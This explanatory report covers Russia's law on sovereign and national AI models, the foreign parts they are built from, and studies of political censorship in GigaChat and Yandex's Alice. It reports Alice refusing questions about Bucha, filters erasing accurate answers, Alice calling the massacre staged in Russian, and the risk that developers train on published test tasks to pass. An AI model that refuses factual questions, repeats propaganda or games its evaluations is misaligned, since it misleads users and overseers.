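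Shadaev argues that this arrangement would let everyone see when a foreign model does a task better, which would give the Russian developer a reason to improve its product. Some participants want to allow only sovereign models, while others want organisations to be free to train open models further. He called this one of the main points of dispute and admitted that it is very hard to compete with good, free open models. Large businesses told the government that Russian models need revenue to fund further investment.

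The compromise would guarantee customers for Russian developers and still give those customers a way to get better results, but the customers would have to pay to run two systems. Whether it encourages improvement depends on who publishes the comparisons and whether a model that repeatedly does worse in them can lose its protected market.

Organisations that already use foreign models in a restricted field will have until 1 September 2032 to replace them. According to sl.legal, the model must have been in use in that field by 1 March 2027, and the data must be processed and stored in Russia. A hospital running Qwen on its own computers could therefore qualify for the delay, unlike one that sends questions to a chatbot in another country.

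### What a developer gains from the status

Only developers of sovereign and national models can receive state support under the law. In early August 2026 the government was planning simpler paperwork, help with renting space in data centres and common tests for the models, according to Известия's *Промпт перемен* (2026). The data-centre benefit would partly replace what was cut from the bill in June.

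Access to state data may be more valuable, because no foreign company can download it. Under rules the ministry drafted in November, developers could train on datasets held by the state and request others not yet in its catalogues. The rules exclude personal data and legally protected secrets. Records of how public services work, for example, could help a Russian model answer questions that a stronger foreign model gets wrong.

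The law also gives these developers a copyright exception. They can train on a protected work without the owner's consent if they obtained their copy lawfully, or if the work is publicly available and no technical barrier restricts access to it. They cannot bypass paywalls or subscriptions. The law does not mention payment, and Denuo assumes that developers will not have to pay. The separate law on personal data still applies, so using a public web page that contains personal data can be unlawful even if the copyright exception covers it.

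The exception applies to the training of sovereign and national models, but officials can grant either status only after they have examined a finished model. A developer must therefore copy the works before it knows whether its model qualifies.

State support could also create legal risks for the developers. Training a large model takes so much money, computing power and data that few companies can enter the market, so the competition authority might treat those that succeed as dominant. The law firm Firm.One says in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) that the risk is especially high for sovereign and national models, because their developers receive state support and may get fields reserved for their products. A dominant company could break competition law by refusing rivals access to large datasets without good reason, or by offering customers discriminatory terms. Firm.One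 sells advice on such risks, and the authority has not brought a case, but the concern is reasonable because the state would be creating a protected market with perhaps two or three suppliers.

Firm.One also points to a separate bill that would classify work with AI as a strategic activity. Foreign investors would then need the government's approval for many deals, including those with companies that merely use AI components in their products. This would make it much harder to arrange the joint ventures that the new law allows.

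### Who decides, and which models are likely to pass

In August 2026 the government set out criteria for national models. Only developers that fully control a model's key components can qualify, according to Sostav's *Правительство определило требования к национальным ИИ-моделям* (2026), and CNews expected many AI companies to fall short. On 27 November the ministry published more precise draft rules for comment. Under the draft, the developer of a national model must independently control its essential characteristics and be free to train it further, even if this changes what the model does. The model must also be trained in Russia, ПРАЙМ reported.

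A company can meet these conditions by downloading open weights, training them further in Russia and running the result on Russian servers, but not by putting its own name on a foreign service and forwarding users' questions to it.

The draft rules describe a long approval process. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would first test whether a model complies with the law and fits the "cultural context". The ministry calls the institute an independent laboratory, although it is one of the government's chosen AI research centres. The developer would then apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and send them to the security agencies for approval. A government commission would make the final decision, and the ministry would enter the model in a register that it plans to make public, according to Sostav. A model that meets every technical condition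 could therefore still fail on security or political grounds.

At the start of December 2026, no model held sovereign or national status because the rules had not yet taken effect. In June, RBC's sources said that Sber's model met the criteria for a sovereign model and that Yandex's met the criteria for a national one. Shadaev expects the first applications in spring 2027. He predicted at least two sovereign models, from more than one developer, and a larger number of national ones.

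Sber says it trained GigaChat from scratch, and outsiders can check that account against the published snapshots. This supports the forecast that GigaChat will qualify as sovereign. Borrowing DeepSeek's designs need not count against it, because Sber can repeat the training without DeepSeek's help.

Alice AI LLM began with weights from Qwen, so it could be a national model at most. YandexGPT 5 Lite and Alice AI Foundation are also candidates for sovereign status, but neither is the main model behind Yandex's assistant, Alice. Yandex could register a sovereign model while most people who talk to Alice use a national one. Sber would have to replace the Alibaba and OpenAI components in Kandinsky 5.0 before seeking sovereign status for it.

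### Are the models foreign underneath?

Critics can fairly say that much of Russia's sovereign AI comes from abroad, but they are grouping together four kinds of dependence with very different risks.

The networks' design is largely foreign. GigaChat uses methods from DeepSeek, and nearly every language model is based on the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. DeepSeek cannot withdraw a method it has already published. Chinese and American developers also borrow from each other's papers, so a borrowed design is a weak reason to call a model foreign.

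Using a foreign model's weights is a stronger form of dependence. Shadaev compared a national model to a three-month-old Chinese baby adopted from a children's home and raised by new parents. The comparison overstates Yandex's role, because Qwen was already well developed when Yandex took it over. Shadaev also noted that open models differ from open software, in which anyone can read all the code. Some of an open model stays closed, such as Qwen's training text, so Yandex cannot check everything that shaped the model's answers.

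Developers also depend on foreign data, though less obviously. Sber already has copies of the foreign text and images it used for training, so nobody can cut it off from them, but they do not cover later events. A Russian developer can also add domestic text, and the promised access to state data would help. How training data affects a model's political answers is a separate question from whether the developer can keep the model running.

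Chips are the most serious weakness. Russian imports of AI-related chips reportedly fell by 84 per cent in 2024, and in May 2026 Sber was looking for Chinese chips. The fall suggests scarcity, but it is a less reliable guide to how many chips Russia has, because trade figures can miss goods that arrive through intermediaries.

A rough calculation shows why Sber could still train GigaChat 4. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token:

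6 × 41 billion parameters × 20 trillion tokens ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations

An Nvidia H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs about 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so about 1,400 of them could do the work in 100 days. The real project would have needed more, because engineers also run experiments and repeat failed attempts. A state-controlled bank could plausibly gather that many despite sanctions, but serving millions of users and training much larger models would take far more.

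The conditions for sovereign status listed in the law firms' guides do not cover where the chips come from. A model trained entirely on American or Chinese processors can qualify if a Russian company owns the data centre. The law's strictest conditions therefore apply to weights, which a supplier cannot take back after publishing them. It sets no conditions on the origin of hardware, even though hardware wears out and foreign governments can stop Russia from buying more.

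The argument in the Russian developers' favor is that control and reproducibility matter more than where every part came from. This holds for the immediate fear, that a foreign supplier will switch off its service, because Yandex can keep running and changing Alice AI whatever Alibaba does. The argument is weaker over the longer term, because Yandex can start its next generation the same way only if foreign companies keep publishing strong models. Sber can train from scratch, which protects it if they stop but costs much more.

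Business customers seem less concerned about origin. On Yandex AI Studio, the cloud platform where companies build their own AI services, Yandex's models accounted for 54 per cent of tokens in the first half of 2026. Three foreign model families accounted for another 42.2 per cent, even though Yandex has an incentive to promote its own products. Qwen had 21.2 per cent, DeepSeek 13.5 per cent and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, 7.5 per cent. The 54 per cent figure overstates the share of home-made models if it includes Alice AI LLM.

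## What do the models refuse to say, and what does the state want them to say?

To qualify as sovereign or national, a model must have approved values as well as approved origins. Two years before the law introduced that values requirement, Russian officials were already unhappy with how domestic chatbots handled politics. At first they complained mostly that the chatbots refused to answer.

At a forum in St Petersburg in May 2024, Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential Human Rights Council, criticised Yandex's assistant, Alice, and VK's rival assistant, Marusia. Neither would answer the questions "Who does Donbas belong to?" and "What happened in Bucha?", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants*. Donbas is the part of eastern Ukraine that Russia claims to have annexed, and Bucha is the town near Kyiv where Russian forces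 massacred civilians in early 2022. Fadeyev had expected harsh propaganda from ChatGPT, but found that it gave each side's opinion in turn.

Alexander Krainov of Yandex replied that on some subjects the company risked criminal prosecution. "Avoiding an answer is the best thing we can do right now," he said, because a wrong one would probably get the assistant banned. Since March 2022 it has been a crime in Russia to spread what the state considers false information about its armed forces. A language model generates a new answer each time and sometimes invents facts, so its owner can't guarantee that its answers will comply with such a law, and it is much easier to guarantee that the model will refuse to answer.

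Igor Ashmanov, a member of Fadeyev's council, saw no sense in a chatbot telling a child that one source blames the Russians for Bucha while another calls it a fake. "The child should have one answer," he said, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*. Earlier that month Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about American laws on seizing Russian assets and about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. Refusals drew criticism and an accurate answer could break the law, so the official version was the only safe reply about Bucha.

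### How often the models refuse

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues at Ghent University in Belgium measured political refusals across 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists, soldiers and political scientists, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages the model supported.

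This produced 156,486 answers. Another language model compared each one with the person's Wikipedia page and labelled it a match, a mismatch or a refusal. Refusals made up 3.3 per cent, or about 5,200 answers. The team excluded the mismatches, a further 8.8 per cent, reasoning that a company is unlikely to make its model fabricate answers on purpose.

The researchers count any refusal, error message or stock reply given in place of an answer as "hard censorship", whether or not anyone intended it. They also searched for identical wording in responses to different questions, to find canned refusals, which are prewritten replies that replace the model's own answer. A canned refusal suggests a filter outside the model. If the wording varies, the model probably generated the refusal itself, either because of its training or because it knew nothing about the person.

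GigaChat and YandexGPT stood out for hard censorship. Both refused most often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. Canned refusals came mainly from these two models, and occasionally from one made by the Chinese company Baidu. YandexGPT also generated many refusals that were not canned. When the team asked it in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former American president, it said that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search engine.

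The pattern fits Krainov's account of a company avoiding risk at home, but the study cannot establish why the models refused. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which a policy aimed at Russian readers would not explain. The researchers found that some apparent refusals were admissions of ignorance, and they say outsiders often cannot judge intent. They tested a preview of GigaChat Max and the cheaper "Lite" version of YandexGPT 4, both from 2024. Sber and Yandex have since released several more generations. The requests were about people, not the war in Ukraine, so the results do not show what either model would have said about Bucha.

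Western and Chinese models, like Russian ones, refuse to answer some political questions. With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused more often than any other Western model, most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about Chinese figures.

Noels and colleagues also looked for "soft censorship", where a model's answer omits important facts that most other models mention. They checked each description for facts such as a war crime the person had committed or a human right they had defended. If at least 80 per cent of the models that gave a valid description mentioned a fact, leaving it out counted as soft censorship. YandexGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Baidu's model had relatively high rates.

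This is weaker evidence than the refusals, partly because the three models wrote shorter answers and so had less room for any given fact. Most of the models in the comparison were Western, so the facts they tended to include became the standard for judging the rest. The people born in a country also include both its rulers and their opponents, and leaving out an accusation against a ruler means something different from leaving out one against an opponent.

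### What Alice says about the war

In January 2026, Policy Genome, a project founded by the Ukrainian researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, published an audit that put seven questions about the war to Alice, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Ukrainian and Russian. According to Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article, *Russia's war in Ukraine*, each question concerned a known theme of Russian propaganda, such as the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. Samokhodskyi's opinion article for the Kyiv Independent, *I tested Russia's AI*, describes the same audit, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

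| Language of the question | Alice's answers |
|---|---|
| Russian | Endorsed propaganda in 86 per cent of cases |
| Ukrainian | Mostly refusals or pro-Kremlin answers |
| English | Refused in 86 per cent of cases |

With seven questions in each language, 86 per cent means six out of seven, and one different answer would have moved the figure by 14 percentage points. Even if the seven were a random sample of questions about the war, the true share of propaganda in Alice's Russian answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 per cent to nearly 100. But Samokhodskyi chose subjects on which the Kremlin has a well-known false story. The result therefore shows that Alice repeated most of the stories he tested, but it doesn't measure the share of all Alice's answers about the war that are false.

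The difference between languages is harder to dismiss. Res Publica, a Lithuanian publication that repeats the audit's figures, adds that Alice refused none of the questions in Russian. Of the 14 English and Russian answers, six were therefore refusals, all in English. If language had no effect, all six would be in English by chance only about once in 430 audits.

Samokhodskyi, who designed the test, campaigns against Russian propaganda. Some of his classifications need little judgement. For example, a chatbot that calls the Bucha massacre staged is wrong. His classifications of answers about who "provoked" the war are more open to dispute. The Western models endorsed no propaganda and were accurate in 86 to 95 per cent of answers, but he accused them of "false balance" when they treated responsibility for the invasion as a matter of perspective.

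Fadeyev's complaint allows a rough comparison over time. In 2024 Alice refused to answer questions about what had happened in Bucha. By January 2026 it was telling people who asked in Russian that the massacre was staged. On this question, at least, Alice had come to give the single official answer that Ashmanov wanted, although the audit does not show that officials ordered the change.

A newer test suggests that Alice will now state some basic facts about the war. Russia Matters, a project at Harvard University, put nine questions to chatbots from five countries on 21 July 2026. When asked what year the war began, Alice gave 24 February 2022, the date of the full-scale invasion, as did Claude and the French chatbot Mistral. This answer does not contradict the audit, because giving the date does not assign blame for the war.

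### Where the political answers come from

A developer can shape a model's politics at three points. The choice of training text determines which accounts of an event the model is trained on and how often each appears. Tuning then trains the model which account to give and when to decline. A separate program can also filter users' questions or the model's replies. Filters are the quickest to change because they require no retraining.

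The evidence for filters is good. Canned refusals point to them, and Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice's screen as it answered a question in English about Bucha. Alice wrote that Russian forces were responsible, and a few seconds later replaced the text with a refusal. An output filter would do this if it checked the text while the model was still writing and detected a forbidden subject partway through. The recording suggests that, at least in English, training had left the accurate account in place and another part of the system removed it, although the headline of his article is that Alice has been "trained to lie".

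In its Russian answers, Alice argued for the Kremlin's version, which a filter that only blocks text cannot explain. Training text is one likely source. DeepSeek, whose Chinese developer does not answer to Russian censors, endorsed propaganda in two of its seven Russian answers (29 per cent), while its English and Ukrainian answers were mostly accurate. Noels and colleagues cite a similar finding that Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, the standard in mainland China, but not when they wrote in traditional ones. Censorship of a country's internet can thus affect a model even when its developers did not intend it.

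Alice's answers endorsed propaganda on six questions and DeepSeek's on only two, so training text may not be the whole explanation. Yandex may have added to the effect through tuning, hidden instructions or the web pages that Alice uses, but this is a guess because there were so few questions.

Researchers could learn more by putting the same questions to GigaChat's open-weight model, run on their own computers, and to Sber's online service. If only the online service refused, the cause would probably be a filter or an instruction that Sber added. Yandex built Alice AI LLM on Qwen, so comparing the two models' answers would help show what Yandex changed.

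### How the state plans to test values

The 2026 law lets the government decide how to do the values check. In October Российская газета, the government's newspaper, reported that officials were still drafting the rules on values. The independent channel TV Rain found a draft on the government's website at the end of November.

Under the draft, the federal budget would pay for the tests by the Institute for System Programming. The developer would disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, and give the institute unlimited access to the interface that other programs use to query the model. The institute would then give the model test tasks and compare its answers with reference data, partly by using other neural networks as graders. The Ghent team used much the same technique, with Wikipedia as the reference. The draft would let the state choose the reference data, and that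 choice heavily affects the results.

Testing by a single institute is more restrictive than companies expected in the summer. CNews, citing Ведомости, reported that the authorities and business had agreed in August to let several independent laboratories do the testing instead of one appointed organisation. A choice of laboratories would have protected developers from one examiner's eccentric reading of the values, though it would also have let them look for the most lenient examiner.

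The draft calls for publishing the test tasks and updating them no more than once a year. Outsiders could then see what the state asks of its models and give foreign models the same tasks. But developers could also train their models on the published tasks, so a pass may show only that they did so. The MERA benchmark now uses secret questions for this reason.

Developers will have to supply answers the state accepts if the graders count a refusal as a failure. If a refusal counts as compliance, the easiest way to pass is to add more filters, and the models will keep refusing to answer the questions that annoyed Fadeyev.

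### The argument over the check

Officials present the check as a defence. On 26 November 2026 Putin said that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly" suggests them to millions of users and shapes their consciousness, according to Вести. He concluded that Russia must set its own standards for the safety, quality and behaviour of its models. Коммерсантъ reported that he also asked state bodies and scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training, and called this a matter of sovereignty over "our thinking".

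Research supports part of this argument. The Ghent team found that models from different countries differ in what they will say about politicians, and it cites other studies that found ideological leanings in popular models. But these differences do not prove that using a model changes a person's values, which is the part of Putin's claim that would justify state control. Putin also said that Russia should not only preserve its identity but prove the advantages of its values.

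Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko gave a more commercial reason, telling Interfax that "it was important for us to give Russian AI its own color" to encourage its use in critically important fields. Traditional values seem unlikely to make a model better at running a power grid. They are more relevant in schools, one of the first places where the government wants to use these models.

Critics see the law as a means of control. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* argues that Russia is turning AI into a tool for imposing state ideology. The organisation is Ukrainian and hardly neutral, but there is evidence for its concern beyond the law itself. Krainov's admission in 2024 shows that a leading developer was already suppressing answers because it feared the authorities. The values check gives developers another reason to censor in advance, since they could lose state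 support and access to protected markets if their models fail.

BFM.ru reported in August that the test would be voluntary. In this respect the Russian rule is milder than China's, which requires generative AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". But a company that wants to sell to schools or ministries will have to pass the test if the government reserves those markets for approved models.

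Russian film distributors already face a stricter version of the same standard. Since 1 March 2026, a law has banned the distribution, including online, of films and other audiovisual works that "discredit" traditional values or promote their rejection (Bondarev, 2026, *Federal Law No. 324-FZ extends "traditional values" restrictions to online audiovisual content*). Officials can refuse or revoke a film's distribution certificate on these grounds. They can watch a finished film before deciding, but a chatbot produces new text for every user, so a cautious developer has to block whole subjects to be sure of avoiding a forbidden sentence.

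### Whose values?

AI researchers use the term "value alignment" for trying to make a system act on human values. The Russian check fits this description in a technical sense. Developers everywhere tune their models towards some behaviours and away from others, then test the result. Western companies also make choices about politics that many of their users would reject.

In Russia, the state defines the values, in an official policy that Putin approved by decree in November 2022 (*Указ Президента РФ от 09.11.2022 N 809*). They include life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, strong families and historical memory. Many people in Russia and elsewhere would endorse most of these, but the list is too general to settle how a model should answer a difficult question. A grader could cite human rights and historical memory to justify a full account of the killings in Bucha, or patriotism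 to justify denying them. Whoever writes the reference answers will decide which value prevails, and under the draft, ordinary Russians have no say in that.

Who killed the civilians in Bucha is also a question of fact, so a patriotic model and a cosmopolitan one should give the same answer. Ashmanov and Samokhodskyi both object to chatbots that present two sides, but Samokhodskyi appeals to court findings and United Nations investigations, while Ashmanov argued that children need a single answer. A fair test of values would score factual accuracy separately and assess values only on questions where people can reasonably disagree. The Russian test could not do this even if its designers wanted to, because models must also comply with Russian law, which makes some accurate statements about the war a crime.
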